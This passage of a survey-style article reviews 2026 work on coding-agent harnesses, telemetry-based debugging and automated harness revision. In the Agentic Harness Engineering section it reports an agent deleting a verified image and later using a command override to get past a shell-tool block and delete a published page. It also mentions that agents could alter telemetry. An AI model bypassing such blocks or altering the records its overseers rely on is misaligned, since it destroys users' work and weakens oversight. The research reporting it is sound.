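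In *Harness Engineering*, a response on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler also objects that the measures mostly protect the code's internal quality and that the account doesn't include verifying what the software does. Lopopolo describes Codex operating the application and recording videos of a bug before and after the fix. But Lopopolo's post gives no figures on how often features worked as intended, and agents did most of the reviewing.

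### Local traces at Cloudflare

OpenAI's team built its own telemetry setup, but in August 2026 Cloudflare added a ready-made one to the development tools for Workers, its service for running programs on its network. The tools now record traces whenever someone runs a Worker locally, according to Cloudflare's *AI agents can debug Workers with local tracing*. The traces cover incoming requests, outgoing web requests and calls to services such as databases and queues, and the developer doesn't have to change the program.

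If the tools detect a coding agent, they print the address of a local interface in the terminal. There, the agent can look up which requests the interface accepts, then search the traces and logs with SQL through a read-only endpoint.

Khant, Pattikonda and Shah, in *Your agent can now debug Workers with local tracing*, give the example of a shop whose order page returns error 500, a general code for a server failure. The trace shows that the program read the shopping cart, failed to save the order because the database had no column named `delivery_window`, and never reached the message queue. The agent finds that the repository contains a script to add the column, but nobody has run it on the local database. It runs the script, sends the order again and checks the new trace.

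Khant and colleagues say that without traces, the agent would have to add log messages around each operation and rerun the request until it found the one that failed. They don't measure the time or tokens saved. Their example also assumes that the agent can see the database's error message only in the trace, but many programs would print it in the terminal anyway.

### Sentry's search for slow operations

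OpenAI and Cloudflare give the agent a test copy of the program. In autumn 2026, an engineer at Sentry instead gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to traces from the company's live service. Sentry's post *Finding performance wins in our own traces with a coding agent* describes the results and invites readers to sign up for the monitoring software the engineer used, which Sentry sells.

The agent ranked operations by how often they ran and how long they took. Both matter because a 2 ms query that runs 10,000 times a second uses 20 seconds of database time every second, spread over many connections, while a five-second report that runs once an hour uses almost none. For each candidate, the agent gave the file and line, an estimate of the weekly volume and a link to an example trace.

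The engineer then picked one for the agent to investigate. The agent read the code and its history, explained what might break and, if the fix still looked sound, opened a draft for review. In short prompts, the engineer asked whether a change was risky, whether the agent had tested the new query, and whether a colleague had already started on the same fix. The engineer also told the agent to leave some areas alone, because they didn't know that code well enough to change it confidently.

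One trace led to a cause outside the server, Sentry's own command-line tool. The tool generated most of a busy endpoint's traffic by going through an organisation's full list of repositories on every build. One organisation with about 16,000 repositories did this roughly every 40 seconds. Sentry changed the tool and added a database index, a sorted structure that speeds up searches, for customers still using the old version.

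Most of the fixes changed only a line or two.

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Check that an event has a certain property before running an update | About 10,000 updates a second almost disappeared |
| Reuse project data already in memory | About 143 million fewer queries a week |
| Load related records together | About 29 million fewer queries a day |
| Add the index for lists of repositories | Average database time fell from 30 to 9.2 ms, but requests were not consistently faster |
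| Write to the cache once instead of once per issue | 51 ms fell to 1.2 ms in one example |
| Work around a poor choice by the database's query planner | 180 ms fell to 0.2 ms on a copy of the database |

The query volumes are estimates from a sample of spans. For some fixes, Sentry compared response times with the same hours of the previous day, which accounts for daily traffic patterns but not for other changes released in between. The post also omits how many of the agent's proposals the engineer rejected, so readers can't judge how reliable the proposals were.

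### One slow query, from span to fix

Sentry's largest reported speed-up for a single query involved GroupHistory, a table with one row for each change in an issue's status. The program needed the most recent row with any of five statuses. The query caused about 8% of disk reads on the main database in Sentry's EU region and 3% in its US region.

The span contained the text of the query, which the agent could examine. To return one row, the database read and sorted every row that matched. The agent's version asks for the newest row of each status separately and lets the program choose between the results:

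```
Before: newest row for this issue with status 1, 2, 11, 12 or 13

After:  newest row for this issue with status 1
        newest row for this issue with status 2
        ... and so on for 11, 12 and 13
        keep the newest of these rows
```

If the index sorts rows by issue, then status, then date, the rows for each status within an issue are in date order, so the database can go straight to the newest one. For an issue with 100,000 matching rows, the old query reads all of them and the new one reads about five. Both return the same answer because the newest row overall is also the newest for its status. The results could differ only if two rows had exactly the same date.

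The agent tested the change with `EXPLAIN ANALYZE`, which runs a query and reports each step the database took and how long it took. It ran both versions on a read-only copy of the database. For the issue with the most history, the time fell from 935 ms to 0.4 ms with the data already in memory. A small test database might have hidden the problem, because sorting a few dozen rows takes almost no time.

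After the release, the query's disk reads fell to nearly zero. Status changes became about 30% faster in the US region and 13% faster in the EU. These gains are much smaller than the query's speed-up because changing a status involves other work, and most issues have far less history than the one in the test.

`EXPLAIN ANALYZE` doesn't return the query's rows, so an agent can use it to confirm that the new query is faster, but needs a separate test to confirm that the new query gives the same answer.

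### What telemetry can verify

Telemetry can show how long an operation took, whether it raised an error and how many times it ran. In one Sentry trace, for example, a single request ran the same 140 ms query twice. Telemetry is better evidence than the agent's own report because it comes from the running program, though an agent that can edit the program can also change what it records.

Telemetry can't show whether a feature does what the user wanted. A calendar application could export a file in 40 ms, with no errors and no repeated queries, and still write every meeting in UTC. If the developers recorded each export's time zone as an attribute, the agent could check it, but someone would first have to decide that the right value is the user's own time zone.

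Gao, Tian and colleagues (*ORCA*, 2026) met this limit when testing a system that repairs microservices, applications made up of many small programs communicating over a network. ORCA compares telemetry from a failing run with telemetry from a normal one, proposes a fix, then replays the same traffic to see whether the signs of failure have diminished. In one application, the researchers planted faults that made functions return wrong values. These faults left so little sign in the logs, metrics and traces that the researchers relied mainly on ordinary tests to judge the repairs.

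A weaker failure signal doesn't guarantee a repair. On 150 cases based on real incidents, 45 of ORCA's patches reduced the signal, but when the researchers read those patches, they confirmed that only 31 addressed the fault.

### Debugging with and without runtime data

The company accounts don't show whether an agent without telemetry would have found the same fixes. Most controlled tests give the agent runtime data from a single program, not traces of a whole service like Sentry's. ORCA's own test doesn't settle the question because the researchers removed the written description of the problem along with the summary of the telemetry. With both removed, the number of successful patches fell from 45 to 13.

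In *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a tool that shows one function call at a time, with its inputs, its result and every change it made to the program's variables. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 55.0% without the tool. An ordinary debugger, which steps through a program line by line, raised the score only to 55.8% and cost more. Each step needed another model call, and the agent gave up on the debugger in 53% of the tasks where it tried it.

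In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) also found little benefit from a debugger. They ran two newer models three times each on the same benchmark. With a shell, in which an agent can print any value, both models averaged 56.7%. Adding a debugger raised this to 57.9% and 58.1%, while replacing the shell with a debugger lowered it to 40.3% and 49.6%. In a single preliminary run, one of the models had done slightly better with the debugger than with the shell, but the repeated runs reversed this result.

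Runtime data may help only with certain mistakes. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, use information theory to explain why it should help at all. If any of 32 lines is equally likely to contain the fault, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one. The program's output determines that result, and the full trace determines the output, so

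I(L; result) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace),

where I(L; x) is the information that x gives about the faulty line L. This limits what a model could learn from each kind of feedback, but a model may be unable to use everything in a trace.

Adnan and Kuhn then took programs that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to repair in five attempts. They compared adding the variables' values to the code as comments with writing new programs from scratch, each with up to six model calls per task. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, adding the values repaired 299 of 1,014 programs (29.5%, though the paper's abstract gives 26.7%), while starting from scratch succeeded for 227. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, adding the values repaired 22 of 449, while starting from scratch succeeded for 29, a difference that could be due to chance. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that models more often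 misunderstand competition problems, and a trace doesn't show that a program is solving the wrong problem.

Newer models can find simple faults without running anything. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 one-line faults in short programs and disguised the programs by rewriting them. Given the code and a task description, three current models found 96.7–99.9% of the faults in the disguised versions. Instructing them to run the code and use a debugger removed about 60% of the remaining errors for two of the models but used 14.7–27 times as many tokens. The third had already found 99.9% and did not improve. The programs were typically 8 to 19 lines long before the researchers added faults, so the result is weak evidence of how well models would find faults in a million-line service.

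Performance work depends more on measurement, because slow code can look reasonable. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. After each edit, the system runs the relevant tests, profiles the program again and asks the agent to continue, for up to five rounds, then keeps the fastest correct version. With GPT-5.1, it matched a human expert's speed-up on 39.2% of the tasks in GSO, a set of optimisation problems from real projects, compared with 19.6% for OpenHands using the same model. PerfAgent also beat the best of five independent attempts at a lower cost, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the profiler's effect, because PerfAgent also added the tests and the extra rounds.

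*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MicroPerf-Bench, whose tasks are the closest to the work at OpenAI and Sentry. It contains 65 deliberately slowed versions of seven microservice applications. The score is the share of the lost speed that the agent recovers. If the researchers' change raised the average response time from 100 to 200 ms and the agent brought it down to 150 ms, the agent would score 50 out of 100. Agents get no credit for speed gained by switching off logging, tracing or security checks.

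The best of nine combinations of model and harness averaged a score of 42.0. The most common failure was a change that kept the application working but didn't make it faster, which suggests that the agents had trouble finding the cause of the delay. The agents could run a load test while they worked, but their instructions did not explicitly tell them to measure anything. Scores varied substantially between applications and between repeated runs. The nine averages don't compare agents with and without traces, so they don't show how much telemetry would help.

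## Revising the harness from execution traces, 2026

OpenAI engineers revised Codex's harness themselves, for example by replacing an overlong AGENTS.md file with pointers to other documents. During 2026, several research groups automated this kind of revision. In their systems, a coding agent reads traces from many runs and edits the harness, then the system reruns the tasks to see whether the edit helped. The self-editing agents of 2025 worked similarly, but one of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, based each edit on the log of a single failed task. The newer systems compare failures across many tasks, and some also compare every version of the harness they have tried.

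### The loop and its objective

Shah and Kathrotia divide the outer loop into four stages. During diagnosis, the system runs the current harness on development tasks and looks for recurring failures. A model then proposes edits to the harness. During validation, the system checks that the new code runs and that the agent still succeeds at tasks it could already do. Deployment usually means merging the edit into the default harness, though some systems keep an archive of variants or choose a different harness for each task.

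The diagnosis has to separate faults in the harness from limits of the model. If the agent describes the right fix but its editing tool rejects the format, or if it solves the task on one attempt in five, a better harness might help. If every tool works and every attempt fails on the same piece of logic, Shah and Kathrotia recommend proposing no edit to the harness. Rerunning the calendar task would help classify its failure. If some attempts open `csv_writer.py`, the model can find the bug, and a change to the harness could make it do so more often.

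Shah and Kathrotia write the goal of the whole process as a constrained optimisation:

maximise E[R(τ)] over all harnesses h,
subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ B and G(h, h₀) = 1.

Here τ is the trace of a run with harness h. R(τ) is 1 if the verifier accepts the work and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the success rate. C(τ) is the number of tokens the run uses, and B is the budget per task. The acceptance test G equals 1 only if the edited code runs and the new harness does no worse than the starting harness h₀ on validation tasks held out from the diagnosis.

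Suppose the starting harness solves 60% of tasks using 400,000 tokens per task, and the budget is 500,000. A version that solves 68% with 900,000 tokens exceeds the budget, but one that solves 66% with 450,000 is allowed unless it does worse than the starting harness on the validation tasks.

The expected values are taken over every task the agent might meet. Nobody can measure them, so each system estimates them from a benchmark, and an unrestricted search can overfit to the benchmark's tasks.

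### Meta-Harness: searching the full record

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a full record of every harness it tries, in a folder containing the harness's source code, scores and run traces. The editing agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, searches these folders with ordinary command-line tools, works out what went wrong and writes a new harness. The system then tests the new harness and adds a folder for it. A typical search covers about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use a formula to choose which earlier version to build on, but Meta-Harness leaves that choice to the editing agent.

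The record is much too large for a model's context window. Testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens. The earlier text-optimisation methods that Lee and colleagues reviewed gave the model at most about 30,000 tokens per step. In the most demanding experiment, the editing agent opened a median of 82 files per round.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the traces are worth this much reading by varying what the editing agent could see. It could always see the code and scores of earlier harnesses.

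| Added to code and scores | Accuracy of the median harness | Accuracy of the best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The median harness from the search with full traces beat the best one from either of the other searches. Adding summaries made almost no difference to the median, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the summaries leave out the details needed to connect a failure to its cause. However, the tasks were text classification, such as predicting the criminal charge from a description of a case. Coding traces are longer, so reading them in full takes more tokens, but a summary also has to leave out more.

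The accuracies in the table come from the examples that guided the search. On held-out examples, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the 2025 playbook method, and added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt.

For coding, Lee and colleagues started from two strong human-designed harnesses for Terminal-Bench 2. With Opus 4.6, the resulting harness solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the better of the two. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it solved 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best competing harness. Each difference is about two of the 89 tasks.

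The search also used the same 89 tasks as the final score. Lee and colleagues argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that other teams also tune their harnesses to it. They checked the new code for text specific to individual tasks, by hand and with a program. That check would find an answer written into the harness, but it could miss a general setting, such as a turn limit, that happens to suit these tasks.

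The search log shows how a longer record can help. Early on, the editing agent changed both the harness's structure and the wording of its prompt, and two versions in a row scored worse. The agent found that both versions shared the new wording, so the scores couldn't show whether the structural changes had caused the drop. It then tested the structural changes without the new prompt. Later it tried a smaller addition that left the existing parts unchanged, and this became the best version of that search.

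### Agentic Harness Engineering: edits with predictions

In Agentic Harness Engineering, Lin and colleagues require the editing agent to predict what each edit will do. They also store the harness as separate files, so that the system can undo one edit without disturbing the rest. The files are of seven types:

- the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions
- descriptions of the tools
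- the code of the tools
- middleware, which is code that runs before or after a model call or tool call
- skills, which are instructions that the agent loads when they are relevant
- settings for subagents
- long-term memory, which holds lessons from earlier runs

The starting harness has only a short prompt and a tool for running shell commands. One agent does the tasks, the Agent Debugger reads the traces, and the Evolve Agent edits the harness. All three use GPT-5.4, so the improvement can't come from a stronger model's advice.

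Each round has five steps:

1. The coding agent attempts every task twice.
2. The system compares the results with the predictions from the previous round and reverts edits that did not work.
3. The Agent Debugger reads the traces of each task together and writes a report on why the attempts failed or succeeded. It then condenses all the reports into an overview.
4. The Evolve Agent reads the overview, then individual reports where it needs more detail, and edits the harness.
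5. For every edit, the Evolve Agent records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.

The Evolve Agent therefore works mainly from summaries, which helped little in Lee and colleagues' experiment. It can still open the original traces to check a report, so the two designs are less opposed than they seem.

In the `path-tracing` task, the agent has to render a scene and save the image, which the verifier compares with a reference. At iteration 4, both attempts failed because the agent produced a correct image, checked it, and then deleted it while cleaning up temporary files. The harness's instructions already included a warning against destroying verified results.

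The Evolve Agent responded by adding a rule to the prompt that the files present after a successful final check are the finished work, and by changing the shell tool to enforce that rule. When a final check succeeds, the tool records which files the check used and blocks later commands that would delete them. In the next round, the agent tried to delete the image again, the tool blocked the command, and both attempts passed.

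The Evolve Agent had predicted that the edits would fix four tasks. Three recovered, but the fourth, `configure-git-webserver`, recovered only partly. The tool still allowed deletions if the agent added an override to the command, and at iteration 7 the agent used the override to delete the web page it had just published. The Evolve Agent removed the override for such cases, and both attempts at the task passed at iteration 8.

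The two edits, the prompt rule and the new shell tool, were meant to fix the same four tasks, so the next round's results could not show which one had fixed them. The trace is better evidence because it shows that the agent issued the deletion despite the rule and that the tool stopped it.

Pass@1 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. With two attempts per task, successful attempts rose from 124 to 137 out of 178. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9%, and ACE, applied to the same starting harness, scored 68.9%.

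The score fell from 75.8% to 73.0% by iteration 7, then peaked at iteration 8. The system kept the highest-scoring version, measured on the same tasks it had used to find and repair failures. Fitting the edits to these tasks and choosing the highest of several noisy scores probably both inflated the result, as with the self-editing agents of 2025.

Lin and colleagues then ran the finished harness on SWE-bench Verified without further changes. It solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks, compared with 75.2% for the starting harness, and used 12% fewer tokens. A gain of two tasks is weak evidence that the agent became better at solving unfamiliar problems, though the edits did not lower the overall score. The ACE playbook developed on Terminal-Bench 2 lowered the score to 74.6% and used 29% more tokens than the starting harness.

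**Which parts helped.** Lin and colleagues also added each part of the final harness to the starting harness on its own.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | The 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With the new long-term memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With the new tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With the new middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| With the new system prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
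| With all four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The gains from the three parts that helped on their own add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, the middleware and the prompt all push the agent to recheck its work before finishing. Together they make it spend turns on repeated checks, which may be why the memory alone did better than the complete harness on hard tasks.

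They conclude that concrete facts and mechanisms carry over better than general advice in a prompt. The evidence is limited, since the loss from the new prompt is only about two tasks. The prompt also developed alongside the other parts and depends on them, so testing it alone puts it at a disadvantage. The result also does not show that code is better than text in general, because the most useful part was the memory, a set of 12 written lessons.

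### How good the predictions were

Lin and colleagues scored the agent's predictions by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the named tasks that changed as predicted, and recall is the share of the changed tasks that the agent had named.

| Prediction | Precision | Precision by random choice | Recall | Recall by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
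| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

If the random baseline draws from all 89 tasks, these figures imply that in an average round the agent named about nine tasks as likely fixes and about six tasks recovered, including three of the nine. That gives a precision of 3/9 and a recall of 3/6. Picking nine tasks at random would give an expected precision of about 7% and a recall of about 10%.

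The agent did much worse at predicting which tasks an edit would harm. In each round, it named about five tasks as at risk and about five tasks got worse, but the two groups shared only about one task every two rounds. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent can explain why an edit should help but cannot reliably name the tasks that the edit will break.

The comparison with random choice probably overstates how well the agent predicted fixes. A task can recover only if it failed before, and the agent had just read reports on which tasks failed. If 30 of the 89 tasks had failed at least once, picking nine of those 30 at random would give a precision of 20% and a recall of 30%. The agent would still do better, but by a factor of less than two instead of five. Some tasks would also recover or get worse by chance, even with no change to the harness.

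### Self-Harness: testing each edit before adopting it

An agent that cannot predict what its edits will break needs a test that detects the damage. Agentic Harness Engineering adopts edits immediately and reverts the ineffective ones a round later. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests each edit before adopting it. The model that does the tasks also proposes the edits, using the harness it is about to change.

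The system divides the tasks into two groups and shows the model evidence only from the held-in group. It sorts the failed runs by what the verifier rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed and what kind of behaviour it was. For instance, two runs may both exceed the time limit, one because the agent kept exploring and the other because it waited for a slow download. They need different edits, so the system puts them in different categories. The model receives a description of the most common failure patterns, along with examples of behaviour to preserve and summaries of earlier edits. It then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one pattern.

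The system tests each edit on both groups of tasks. Let Δ_in be the change in the number of successes on the held-in tasks and Δ_out the change on the held-out tasks. The system accepts the edit only if

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_out) > 0.

An edit passes this test if it gains one success on either the held-in or the held-out tasks and changes nothing on the other group, but fails if it gains five successes on the held-in tasks and loses one on the held-out tasks, even though the total rises by four.

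The rule is better at rejecting harmful edits than useless ones. Suppose an edit has no real effect, and the number of successes in each group rises by chance 40% of the time, falls 40% of the time and stays the same 20% of the time. Neither group gets worse in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6). This includes the 4% in which neither group changes, so the system would accept 32% of such edits. Zhang and colleagues repeat the tests to reduce the influence of luck. This makes harmful edits easier to detect, but after a useless edit the count is still as likely to rise as to fall.

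If several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them. The rule has tested each edit separately, but Lin and colleagues' results show that parts that help individually can interfere with each other. The next round measures the merged harness, but only as the baseline for new edits.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 180 from AppWorld. These are the success rates on the held-out tasks before and after the harness was revised.

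| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

Every score rose, but the system used the held-out tasks to decide which edits to keep, so they are not an independent test. The model never saw traces from these tasks and so could not write edits for particular ones, but the selection rule still favours edits that happen to do well on the group. Some gains are also very small. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5 gained one additional success in 66 attempts.

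The edits differed by model. MiniMax M2.5 sometimes explored the data at length and finished without writing the required answer file. Its revised harness instructs it to create a first version of the file early, and after 50 tool messages adds an instruction to stop repeating the same approach and take the smallest remaining step. In one run with the original harness, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had trouble editing a script it was supposed to deliver, deleted the script and stopped. Its revised harness responds to a tool error with an instruction to create the missing file. GLM-5's revised harness instructs it to make sure that programs it installs remain available to later shell commands.

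### Weak starting points and stronger editors

The starting harness in these experiments was deliberately minimal, which left a lot of room for improvement. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied Self-Harness to the same Qwen model but started from mini-SWE-agent, a small human-designed harness. They also applied Meta-Harness, with the stronger Opus 4.8 proposing the edits. Both searches used Python tasks from other collections, so the three benchmarks below did not influence the edits.

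| Harness for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, unchanged | 61.0% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| Self-Harness, edits by Qwen | 65.2% | 54.3% | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| Meta-Harness, edits by Opus 4.8 | 69.1% | 56.5% | 64.8% | 63.5% |

Self-Harness raised the average by only 2.3 points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same model gained 22 points on SWE-bench Verified, from 19.5% to 41.5% over both groups of tasks. The improved score was still well below the 61.0% the model reached with an unchanged mini-SWE-agent. The two experiments used different selections of tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the larger gain came from repairing a poor starting harness.

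The edits by Opus 4.8 raised the average by 5.7 points. The two methods differ in more than the model that proposes the edits, so comparing them doesn't isolate the benefit of a stronger editor. Wei and colleagues provide a closer comparison, using a method that alternates between revising the harness and training the model. It reached 71.6% on SWE-bench Verified when Opus 4.8 edited the harness and 69.5% when the model edited its own.

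Shah and Kathrotia cite other experiments in which mid-sized models that could follow instructions reliably proposed edits about as effective as those of frontier models. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger editor still helps somewhat, though the model could also improve its harness without one.

### More reliable or more capable

Agentic Harness Engineering instructs its Evolve Agent to look for tasks that the coding agent solves on some attempts but not others, and to make the successful approach the default. This can raise pass@1 without enabling the coding agent to solve any new tasks. Pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, helps distinguish more consistent success from an ability to solve new tasks.

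In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used both measures to study harnesses produced by Meta-Harness. On LawBench, a set of tasks about criminal charges, the revised harness raised the pass@1 of GPT-OSS-20B by 25.1 points, putting it 16.1 points ahead of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the original harness. With 64 attempts per task, the small model's gain shrank to 3 points. It solved 56 of the 100 tasks at least once, up from 53 before the revision, because it solved seven new tasks but no longer solved four others. The larger model solved 60.

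A harness can make an agent more capable when it changes what information the agent gets. One question in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from several documents, concerned the producer of the film *Blow Out*. With the original harness, the model's second search only restated the question, and it never found the relevant article in 128 attempts. With the revised harness, the model searched for a name it had identified from the first results. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

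Such cases were too rare to change the overall result on difficult questions. With 128 attempts, the share of hard HotpotQA questions solved at least once rose from 70.7% to at most 73.2%, while a larger model with the original harness reached 78.0%. The share rose more on hard AppWorld tasks, where the agent acts through code and sees the results, from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. Kim and colleagues did not test software repair, but coding agents also depend on searching and on the results of their actions.

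Greater reliability is valuable in itself to users of coding agents, because most requests get a single attempt. Solving a task once in 64 attempts is useful only if a verifier can identify the successful attempt.

### A loop with human feedback

Outside benchmarks, a team revising its own agent often has no ready-made tests. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* shows how developers can start from human feedback instead. In its example, the coding agent Codex revises the harness of a financial analyst agent, which answers questions about a fictional software company that a buyer is considering.

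1. The analyst agent completes five runs, and the software records their traces.
2. A person and a language model comment on the traces.
3. A model turns the comments into tests that the team can rerun with a testing tool called Promptfoo.
4. A tool called HALO analyses the traces, comments and test results. It ranks possible changes to the harness and writes a file explaining them.
5. Codex implements the changes from that file, and a developer approves them before they take effect.

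The company's documents contain deliberate traps. A sales guide calls the company "SOC 2 complete", which refers to a security audit, but another document shows that it has finished only the Type I audit and is still waiting for the Type II report. If the analyst repeats the guide's claim, a reviewer can point out the mistake, and the new tests can check whether later versions make it again. The error would be hard to find in the trace without knowing which document to trust, because reading the guide is an ordinary, successful tool call.

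OpenAI describes developer approval as a common starting point and suggests that teams can automate more as they come to trust the tests. In the default setup, GPT-5.5 acts as the analyst, comments on the traces, writes the tests, judges the answers and runs the HALO analysis. The human comments and the developer's approval are therefore the main checks that do not rely on that model. The walkthrough ends after HALO writes its file and before Codex changes anything, so it does not show whether the recommended changes help. Five runs are also a small sample for telling recurring failures from chance ones.

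### Who proposes and who accepts

| System | Who proposes the edits | How the system accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | Claude Code with Opus 4.6, whichever model does the tasks | It selects from all versions by their scores on the search tasks |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | GPT-5.4, which also does the tasks | Edits take effect immediately; the system reverts those that do not work and keeps the highest-scoring version |
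| Self-Harness | The model that does the tasks, in its current harness | A fixed rule requires a gain on one group of tasks and no loss on the other |
| OpenAI's example | HALO with GPT-5.5 recommends changes and Codex implements them | A developer approves them, or the tests do if the team automates approval |

The three research systems use the benchmark's verifier, rather than the editing model, to determine whether an edit worked. This also makes the process fast. A developer could hardly review 60 versions of a harness in the few hours that a Meta-Harness search takes.

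A benchmark score doesn't reflect harm that the tasks don't measure. The shell tool that protected the rendered image in `path-tracing` blocks certain deletions after a successful check. That helps on Terminal-Bench 2, where each task ends once the work is done. In everyday use, someone might later ask the agent to delete those files, and the tool could block the request. A developer reviewing the harness change could notice this problem before the change took effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need stricter acceptance tests than requiring that the pass rate not fall.

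## Whether the fixes an agent learns help on later tasks

The systems that revised harnesses in 2026 mostly judged a harness by its total score with several edits applied together. That score can rise even if some of the edits do nothing or cause harm, and the editing agent in Agentic Harness Engineering could seldom predict which tasks its edits would break. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) separates the ability to write a useful harness change from the ability to benefit from it on later tasks, which a total score combines. Other researchers that year tested learned fixes one at a time, or ran revised harnesses on tasks unlike those used to revise them.

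### Thirty sessions and 125 proposals

*How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) studies `/retro`, a set of instructions for a coding agent to review a finished session and propose changes to its harness. A person decides which changes to adopt. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 worked on 30 problem reports from SWE-bench Verified and then ran `/retro` in the same session, whether or not its fix was correct. The researchers picked ten of the reports at random and the other 20 from projects where sessions often had environment problems, such as tests that failed before the agent had edited anything, so the results don't describe coding tasks in general.

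The sessions produced 125 proposals. Treude and Baltes classified 101 as responses to something that happened in the session, 5 as only loosely connected to the session, and 19 as general recommendations. Of the general recommendations, 18 concerned linters, programs that check code for style and likely mistakes. The instructions in `/retro` encourage such recommendations by treating a project's lack of automatic checks as a finding to report.

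Only nine of the 38 proposed checks that run a program could have reported a failure in the environment as it stood. Most of the others needed a tool that wasn't installed, or would have run only when the agent committed its changes, which it never did in these sessions.

Claude Code implemented 24 of the proposals. Eleven of these produced a change that the researchers could test on another report from the same project, and the researchers added a twelfth change of their own. For each change, they ran five sessions with the original harness and five with the changed one.

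### One line about the test runner

In one session on SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the agent tried to run the tests with pytest, a common testing tool that wasn't installed. It eventually found the project's own test program, `bin/test`. `/retro` found that the project had no context file and proposed a two-line CLAUDE.md. One line contained the name `bin/test` and a warning that pytest was missing. The other was an instruction to run the project's lint checks before finishing.

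On a different SymPy report, all five sessions without the file tried pytest first, and none of the five sessions with it did. If the file had no effect, the chance of this split would be 1 in 252.

However, the median session time rose from 88 to 156 seconds with the file. The likely reason is that all of these sessions followed the second line and ran the lint checks, although Treude and Baltes did not test the two lines separately. Avoiding a failed attempt to start a missing program probably saves only a few seconds. Counting only the pytest attempts would make the file look like a complete success, but deleting it because of the added time would also remove the line about `bin/test`. It may be better to keep that line and drop the one about lint checks.

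### Seven informative tests

Treude and Baltes ran 13 tests of the 12 changes. They counted a test as informative if at least three of the five sessions under the original harness ran into the problem the change was meant to solve. Without this rule, a fix could seem to work only because its problem never came up. Six tests did not qualify. In five of these, the problem existed in the environment, but at most one of the original sessions encountered it. In the sixth, which tested the researchers' own change, no session read the new file or ran the check in it.

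Most of the other changes used a known-failures file, which lists tests that fail even on unedited code. Without one, an agent that sees a failing test often reruns it on the original code to check whether its edit caused the failure. The file is supposed to make that rerun unnecessary.

| Project and change | Original sessions that took the targeted action | Changed sessions that took it |
|---|---|---|
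| SymPy, line naming `bin/test` | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy, list of three failing tests | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy, repair of outdated time data, with a script that checks failures against a list | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sphinx, list of two failing tests | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sphinx, another list of two failing tests | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| SymPy, list for two packages, with a comparison script | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
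| pytest, list of three failing tests | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

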